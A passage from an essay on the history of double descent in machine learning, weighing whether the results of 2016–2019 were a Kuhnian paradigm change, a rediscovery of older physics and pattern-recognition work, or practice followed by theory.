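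Matloff also ran a test in which he predicted the release years of songs from up to 30 audio measurements, together with their squares and products, using random training sets of 250 songs. The error peaked at about 22 measurements, where the model had roughly as many coefficients as training songs, and then fell again. But the second minimum was no lower than the first, so overfitting did not improve the best predictions in this case.

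Textbook authors added double descent but kept the U-shaped curve. *Revisiting the bias variance tradeoff*, a blog post, quotes the second edition of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (2021), co-written by Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, as still calling the curve "a fundamental property of statistical learning", whatever the data or method. A reader's comment under Gelman's post quotes a later section of the book, which demonstrates double descent with minimum-norm curves fitted to 20 observations.

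According to the same reader, the book does not treat this as a contradiction, because a model's number of coefficients is not the same as its flexibility. Curth's effective parameters are based on the same distinction. With this distinction the general statement still holds, but a student who chooses a model by counting its coefficients can no longer rely on the U-shaped curve.

### People who belonged to both camps

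The participants did not divide neatly into statisticians and machine-learning researchers. Peter Bickel, a Berkeley statistician, edited the *PNAS* article on double descent, and the journal classified it under statistics. In 2006 Bickel had co-written the claim that classifiers with no training errors do not approach the best possible rule, and Wyner and colleagues later attacked this claim. Bickel did not necessarily agree with the article he edited, but he helped to publish evidence that was hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. Belkin held posts in both statistics and computer science at Ohio State.

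Trevor Hastie co-wrote both the textbook containing the warning about zero training error and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, one of the founding analyses of double descent. The analysis's four authors also included Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani (not Robert Tibshirani, who co-wrote the textbook). Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani had also written the study of fixed and random inputs that partly inspired Curth. The analysis eventually appeared in the *Annals of Statistics*, the journal that Breiman had found so remote from practice. It had published *Boosting the Margin* in 1998, so theory about prediction algorithms had a place there well before deep learning.

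Peter Bartlett worked on the subject before and after the supposed break. He proved the weight-size theorem and co-wrote *Boosting the Margin* in the 1990s, and he helped prove the theorem on benign overfitting in 2019. One of the theorists who developed the older approach therefore helped to supply what it lacked. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* lists another article by Bartlett on benign overfitting in the proceedings of the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

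Ben Recht is even harder to classify. He and Ali Rahimi introduced random Fourier features, the method behind Belkin's cleanest double-descent curve. In 2016 he co-wrote Zhang's challenge to learning theory, and by 2025 he was attacking the entire textbook account of overfitting.

Reference lists give some evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. The *PNAS* article's 31 references include Bös and Opper's physics paper, Bartlett's theorem, *Boosting the Margin*, and the work on boosting and random forests by Wyner and colleagues, but not Vallet's 1989 experiments or anything by Duin. The clearest gap was therefore in pattern recognition, an engineering field that the story of statisticians against machine-learning researchers leaves out.

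The evidence here about what whole communities knew or ignored is mostly the testimony of participants, many of whom had something to defend. Breiman wanted statisticians to change their ways, and Martin and Mahoney wanted theorists to return to statistical mechanics. Loog and colleagues were defending their own laboratory's record. Wilson calls for bridges between the communities but also has a theory to recommend. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, writes that the computer scientists of the 1990s "largely ignored traditional statistics", but this too is one statistician's recollection. Citation counts or systematic interviews would test such claims better.

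### How the story of a discovery spread

The simplified version spread quickly. In August 2019 the researcher Ian Osband tweeted that the familiar account of bias and variance was "just the first piece of the story". A colleague who had missed the *PNAS* article learned of it from this tweet and explained it in a blog post, *Bias-variance trade-off and the interpolating regime*. Michael Clark likewise wrote *Double Descent* (2021) after a co-worker passed on a review article. It explains the effect to data analysts under the subtitle "Rethinking what we thought we knew".

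*Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, which Evan Hubinger posted in December 2019, was an influential retelling among people concerned with AI safety. Hubinger argued that the inductive biases that lead large networks to predict well might also affect whether they develop goals their designers did not intend. He wrote that double descent "was first discovered by Mikhail Belkin et al." One reader called it perhaps the most striking fundamental discovery in machine learning in 20 years, and another said that the post had noticeably changed their forecasts of AI progress. Writers on the forum where it appeared were still linking to the post in 2026.

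Hubinger was wrong to credit Belkin, and could have learned this from the sources being summarised, since both Belkin and Nakkiran had acknowledged earlier work. But the *PNAS* article had used the phrase "previously unknown", which made the mistake more likely. Hubinger also wrote that early machine-learning models were too small to reach the interpolation threshold. Many were, but most of the networks in Geman's 1992 digit experiment were probably large enough, and the researchers stopped training them early.

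By 2023 the story was being taught. *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* (Frei, Muthukumar and Yang, 2023), a NeurIPS tutorial moderated by Belkin's co-author Daniel Hsu, begins with slides headed "Textbook wisdom". They show the familiar polynomials fitted to noisy points, with degree 5 as the good compromise. A later slide includes the words "Textbooks need an update". But the "Textbook wisdom" slides also show a degree-20 polynomial controlled by regularisation, so even in this version of the story the textbooks allowed large models but advised against letting them fit the noise.

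## Paradigm change and rediscovery as rival descriptions

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, saw rewritten textbooks as one sign of a scientific revolution. People who call the results of 2016 to 2019 a paradigm change are borrowing his term, often loosely, while those who call them a rediscovery are claiming that others found them earlier. Both could be right, since researchers can rediscover an old result and then reorganise their field around it.

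### What a paradigm change requires

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described paradigms as achievements that "provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Most research consists of solving the puzzles a paradigm supplies. Kuhn called the puzzles that resist solution "anomalies". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, a crisis begins when researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its most worrying anomalies, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces it. Authors then rewrite the textbooks. The old and new paradigms are also partly "incommensurable". Their followers disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them, so they have no neutral standard for choosing between the two.

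In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn made the idea easier to apply. He wrote that a paradigm belongs to a group of people rather than to a subject, and that a group undergoing a revolution may have fewer than 25 members. The crisis that leads to the revolution can also come from another group's work. A revolution among learning theorists could therefore be real even if engineers and most statisticians hardly noticed it. But if changes this small count as paradigm changes, using the term does little to show how much has changed.

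### Rediscovery, anticipation and generalisation

The sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes his view that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until others rediscovered them. Merton (1963) remarked that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered even the fact that multiples occur, and added that the point was not to ask who said it first.

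The peak in test error fits Merton's view well. Anyone who uses minimum-norm regression with about as many features as examples is likely to see it, and several groups did between 1989 and 2009.

A rediscovery, in the strict sense, means finding a result without knowing that someone has already established and published it. An anticipation is weaker, because the earlier work contains only part of the later result or lacks the conclusion that later made it important. Skurichina and Duin anticipated the second descent when they improved a classifier by adding useless features, but they did not go on to recommend large models. A generalisation extends a known result to new cases, as when Nakkiran and colleagues extended double descent from small models to modern networks.

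The condition "without knowing it" is awkward for the critics. Advani and Saxe wrote that the final error in their model had long been known, Hastie and colleagues presented their simplest curve as an application of known mathematics, and Belkin and colleagues cited Bös and Opper. Belkin and colleagues seem to have missed the work of Vallet and Duin, which they don't cite, so "rediscovery" applies to part of what they did. The word fits many of their readers better, because those readers thought the whole curve was new.

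*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles, treats papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displace the same earlier reference in later citations. This allows large-scale comparison of discoveries but isn't much help here, because an article that few people cite doesn't displace earlier references, even if it contains the same result as a famous one.

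### Who discovered oxygen?

Kuhn doubted that the question "who discovered it first?" always has an answer. His main example, in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, is oxygen. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier also thought at first that the gas was a purer kind of air. By 1777 he had recognised it as a distinct gas, but he still thought it combined a "principle of acidity" with a substance of heat, neither of which exists.

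Kuhn concluded that discovering something new takes time because it involves finding out both that it exists and what it is. Schindler points out in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* that this tacitly requires the discoverer's idea of the thing to be at least partly correct, since otherwise Priestley would qualify as the discoverer of oxygen. Kuhn never said how correct the idea must be. If it had to be entirely correct, Lavoisier would not qualify either.

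The physicists of the 1990s had a stronger claim to discovery than Priestley. They had seen the peak in test error and, for linear models, had the correct formula for the error on both sides of it. The dispute about priority is partly about what "double descent" means. If it means the error curve of minimum-norm regression, the physicists had both found it and understood what it was. But the term can also mean that very large models of many kinds fit their training data exactly and predict better than the best small ones, which the physicists had not seen.

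Belkin and colleagues also understood the phenomenon only partly. For example, their estimate of the interpolation threshold for ImageNet was far above the number of weights Zhang's network had used to fit nearly all the labels. If partial understanding is a reason to deny the physicists credit, the same standard should apply to the researchers of 2019.

Other episodes in Kuhn's chapter resemble the older neural-network experiments more closely. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, at least one other investigator had seen the same unexplained glow without discovering its cause. Geman and colleagues similarly saw variance fall in their largest networks in 1992 and attributed it to training problems. Kuhn also showed how a standard procedure can hide a discovery. Priestley and Lavoisier tested a gas by mixing two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide and measuring what was left. Oxygen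 left about as much as common air did, so both mistook it for air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing was left. Routine early stopping and weight decay similarly hid the peak in neural networks.

### The argument for a paradigm change

The argument that machine learning went through a paradigm change has four premises:

- The field held the rule against exact fits as a shared standard.
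- The new results broke the rule.
- The field's existing concepts could not absorb the results.
- Practice and teaching changed because of them.

The field accepted the rule that training error should be balanced against capacity. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, calls the search for this balance "the dominant paradigm in supervised machine learning". The warning that a model with zero training error typically predicts poorly appears in the 2001 edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and in the later one.

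But Belkin also writes that, even in the 1990s, the successes of boosting and neural networks were hard to explain in this way. The field then also had margin theory, Bayesian theory and the physicists' theory. Kuhn thought that competing schools were typical of a field before it settles on a single paradigm. The premise is more convincing for the theorists who proved capacity bounds, because they shared the model problem of showing that training and test error are close for every model in a class.

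The results broke some versions of the rule but not others. The U-shaped curve still holds below the interpolation threshold, and Vapnik's theorems remain true. The word "typically" also allows for exceptions. Belkin himself stresses that good prediction does not require an exact fit, and that users of neural networks rarely train to one. The anomaly was that fitting noise exactly often did so little harm, not that it was the best thing to do.

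**The old concepts could not account for the results.** Belkin argues this with an example in which there are two classes and 80% of the labels are randomised in both the training and the test data. Half of the random labels are right by chance, so the best possible classifier errs in 40% of cases, while guessing errs in 50%. For a model with zero training error, the bound on test error consists entirely of the capacity term. That term must be at least 0.4 to be true and below 0.5 to be useful, so it must be accurate to within a factor of 1.25. Typical bounds contain logarithmic factors and constants that are much too loose for this. Belkin adds that the term would somehow have to reflect how noisy the labels are.

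The bit-counting theorem that Wilson recommends partly escapes this argument, because a model that reproduces wrong labels must contain a record of them. For models without training errors, the theorem has a sharper form. A model with test error $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ examples by luck with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ that fits the data exactly therefore satisfies

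$$\text{test error}\le 1-\left(\delta\,P(h)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior weight of the model. If 40% of the labels are wrong, even an ideal code needs about 0.97 bits per example to record which ones. With many examples, and ignoring the space needed to describe the correct pattern, the guarantee is then 49%, just below the 50% error of guessing. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the code needs 0.47 bits per example and the guarantee is 28%, compared with a best possible error of 10%.

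An older tool can therefore account for the anomaly in principle, though not very precisely, and only if the model compresses almost perfectly. Real networks fall far short of this. Even with clean CIFAR-10 labels, the best bound Lotfi and colleagues obtained with a prior fixed in advance was 58.2%. The premise was true of the bounds theorists had in 2016, but it is too strong as a claim about everything their concepts allowed.

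The dates count against the premise that practice and teaching changed because of the results. In the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, the best error rate was 25.8% and nobody entered a deep network. AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4%, about ten points ahead of the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. These figures come from Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Practitioners had therefore adopted large networks well before Zhang's random-label experiments of 2016, and five years before Belkin and colleagues published their curve.

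Kuhn's postscript could save part of the argument, because it allows that one group's work can cause a crisis in another. Engineers changed their methods, and the theorists then had to explain why those methods worked. Belkin writes that theoretical machine learning "faced a crisis" in the 2010s. He reports insults from both sides, with critics comparing the practice of deep learning to alchemy and the theory to looking for lost keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. When Tomaso Poggio introduced Belkin's 2019 MIT talk, *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, he said the work might bring about "small revolutions" in machine learning.

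A revolution also requires a new paradigm that replaces the old one, and the case for that is weaker. In 2021 Belkin set out two regimes in a table. In the classical regime, test error is U-shaped and the best model is hard to find, while in the modern regime, error falls with size and any large model will do. The classical regime still applies below the interpolation threshold and the modern one applies above it, whereas Kuhn thought that two paradigms could coexist peacefully only in rare circumstances. In the abstract of Belkin's talk, the new curve "subsumes" the old one, which sounds more like an extension than a replacement.

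### Deep learning as a paradigm

Dotan and Milli apply Kuhn's idea of paradigms to a different change, the rise of deep learning. They compare paradigms to "model-types" such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. Researchers committed to a model-type try to extend it to new problems, and when it fails they adjust its settings or ask for more data instead of abandoning it. AlexNet served as the exemplar, the achievement that others imitate.

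Dotan and Milli's main claim is that the rise of a model-type also changes how people judge model-types. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision contests with deep networks, but these wins had much less effect than AlexNet's. Dotan and Milli think the size of the ImageNet dataset was an important reason. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million pictures in 1,000 categories, while the established PASCAL contest had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories. After AlexNet, more researchers believed that progress would come from larger datasets and more computing power, the conditions in which deep networks do best.

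This is a limited form of incommensurability. As Dotan and Milli explain, supporters of different model-types disagree about how to measure success but can still understand one another. The same seems true of the dispute about overfitting. Gelman was puzzled by how Zhang used the word "regularisation", yet Hastie wrote both the textbook warning and one of the main analyses of double descent. Dotan and Milli also acknowledge that the comparison with Kuhn is imperfect, because a model-type is not a theory and its users do much less theorising than Kuhn's scientists. Their version of the paradigm argument gets the dates right, but it concerns the choice of neural networks and the conditions for testing them, so it doesn't show that the rule against exact fits was a paradigm.

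### The argument for rediscovery

The rival argument also has four premises:

- The older and newer researchers observed the same phenomenon.
- The older researchers had published it.
- Existing theory already explained it.
- The newer researchers added nothing essential.

The premise that the phenomenon was the same certainly holds for minimum-norm regression, because the formulas agree. It fails for random forests and for networks that learn all their weights, which the older records do not cover. Kuhn also warned against writing history backwards. His example is Isaac Newton, who credited Galileo with a law about the force of gravity, although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces. Crediting Bös and Opper with the whole of double descent would be a similar mistake, because they were asking how long to train a network, not how large to make it.

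The premise that the result was already published is true, and it refutes the phrase "previously unknown". But publication does not show that the field knew the result in any useful sense. Kuhn gives the example of the German chemist Richter, who had noticed regular proportions in some chemical reactions by the end of the 18th century. Chemists used them only in recipes until John Dalton's atomic theory showed how general they were.

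Dalton's theory also led chemists to write old measurements in a new way. They had recorded the two oxides of carbon as 56% and 72% oxygen by weight. They now wrote that one weight of carbon combined with 1.3 or 2.6 weights of oxygen, which made the two-to-one ratio obvious. Putting model size instead of sample size on the horizontal axis had a similar effect, because researchers could then compare the largest model with the best small one on the same data. However, Duin had already made such a plot from real data in 2000, so the new axis alone cannot explain why people paid attention in 2019.

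Existing theory explained the linear case, but for large networks it offered only general principles and no useful numbers until 2017. The critics can cite Wilson only in support of this point, since he does not address the question of priority.

The weakest premise is that nothing essential was new. In Kuhn's view, Dalton mainly gave chemists a different way of doing chemistry, and the experimental laws mattered less. Theorists similarly took a different way of working from the results of 2018 and 2019. Belkin remarks that statisticians had mostly overlooked minimum-norm solutions for noisy data because they preferred to regularise. Vallet had treated this kind of solution as a faulty classifier that needed repair. After 2019, Hastie, Bartlett, Nakkiran, Zhou and others used it as a model problem to study when exact fits are harmless. Engineers took much less from the results, since most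 already used large networks.

### What happened to the textbooks

The 2021 edition of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, which Hastie co-wrote, demonstrates double descent but keeps the rule against exact fits and still presents the U-shaped curve as a general property of learning. If the rule had been a paradigm and had fallen, one would expect the textbook to have withdrawn it.

University courses have changed unevenly. The audience at the 2023 NeurIPS tutorial heard that textbooks needed an update, but in 2026 Gardos's course at Boston University still illustrated overfitting with a ninth-degree polynomial. The example isn't necessarily out of date, because it is correct for the model it shows, and students who fit small models to small datasets still need the warning.

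Wilson opens with "The textbooks must be re-written!" and replies that this would have been unnecessary "had they paid attention" to existing knowledge about generalisation. On this view, the textbooks need correcting because they left out old theory, not because a new theory has replaced it.

Kuhn's account makes the evidence from textbooks hard to interpret. He held that rewritten textbooks disguise revolutions by presenting the new material as an addition to existing knowledge. One would therefore expect a textbook to add double descent to its section on the bias-variance trade-off whether or not there had been a revolution.

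Kuhn suggested another test, which is to check whether researchers have changed which older works they cite, but no source cited here has applied it to this case. One recent article, however, shows no clean break with the older literature. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Elements of Statistical Learning* for the bias-variance trade-off, and Belkin and Hastie for models that do not follow it.

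### Whether simplicity is losing ground

That article, in the journal that had published Belkin's curve, is about whether scientists in general should still prefer simple models. Its 15 authors include cognitive scientists, statisticians and a philosopher. They distinguish between having few parts, such as variables or causes, and being inflexible, which means fitting few possible patterns of data. A model can be simple in one of these ways but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and matter, has many parts but is inflexible because it makes extremely precise predictions.

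Dubova and colleagues accept that double descent weakens the case for limiting the number of parameters. They reproduce an example in which polynomials of degree 3 and 1,000 both predict a cubic function well, while one of degree 20 does not. But they report that simple models often do as well as complex ones at predicting human behaviour, for example in court decisions about reoffending. They conclude that simplicity and complexity are complementary, and suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process, including the training procedure, instead of the model alone.

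Belkin comes close to this position in *Fit without fear*, where he recommends the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. He presents this as a pure form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Both sides therefore still prefer simplicity, but they now apply that preference to the solution that training finds rather than to the number of parameters. This continuity counts against a deep break between two ways of thinking.

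### Whether large language models are overparameterised

Whether a model is overparameterised depends on the amount of data as well as the number of weights. Belkin noted that the largest networks had grown from under a billion weights in 2016 to over a trillion in 2021, but their size alone does not show that they are overparameterised. The success of enormous language models is therefore not enough to prove the old rule wrong, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

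Most large language models are probably not overparameterised during their main training. A common recipe, which Qiu and colleagues used in 2026, is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter and use each token once. If even an ideal predictor would be left with two bits of uncertainty per token, a model would have to store 40 bits per parameter to reproduce its training text exactly, but a parameter usually has only 16 or 32 bits. The shortfall is much greater by Belkin's rule, which requires as many parameters as training examples times outputs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a model has roughly a millionth of the parameters it would need.

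This fits the general absence of double descent from studies of how language models improve with size.

There are exceptions, since companies often adjust a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A model with seven billion parameters that learns from 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each has 3,500 parameters per token and could probably memorise every answer. Repeated training on a small body of text can have a similar effect. But the main successes of language models support using large networks and provide little evidence about exact fits.

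### A change of practice, with theory following

A third description fits the dates better than either of the others. Around 2012, many engineers who had treated large networks as a risk began to use them by default, relying on held-out data to detect any harm to performance. They did this because large networks won contests, not because of any theory. Theorists then assembled an explanation from old and new parts. The old parts include the physicists' error formula, guarantees based on the size of the weights, Bayesian priors and description length. The new parts include the conditions for benign overfitting, informative error bounds for networks with millions of weights, and evidence that the peak appears in many kinds of model.

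This description would be wrong if engineers had adopted large networks because of the papers of 2016 to 2019, or if someone before 2012 had published a theory that predicted how well such networks would perform. Nothing in the sources discussed here shows either.

The paradigm-change description also has weaknesses. The earlier default was never universal, since Caruana and colleagues found in 2000 that a network that was far too large usually did less harm than one slightly too small. The change of 2012 was also more about size than exact fitting, which engineers still often avoid by stopping training early. The description therefore explains why large networks became normal better than it explains why theorists became so interested in interpolation.

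A follower of Kuhn could reply that this is a small paradigm change under another name, confined to a few hundred theorists. That would be more convincing if the theorists had settled on one model problem. Minimum-norm regression came closest around 2019. By 2026, however, Wilson was explaining generalisation by compression, Simon and colleagues wanted a mechanics of training, and theorists were still debating Nagarajan and Kolter's objections to uniform guarantees. In Kuhn's terms, this looks more like a field with several competing schools than one that has replaced its paradigm.
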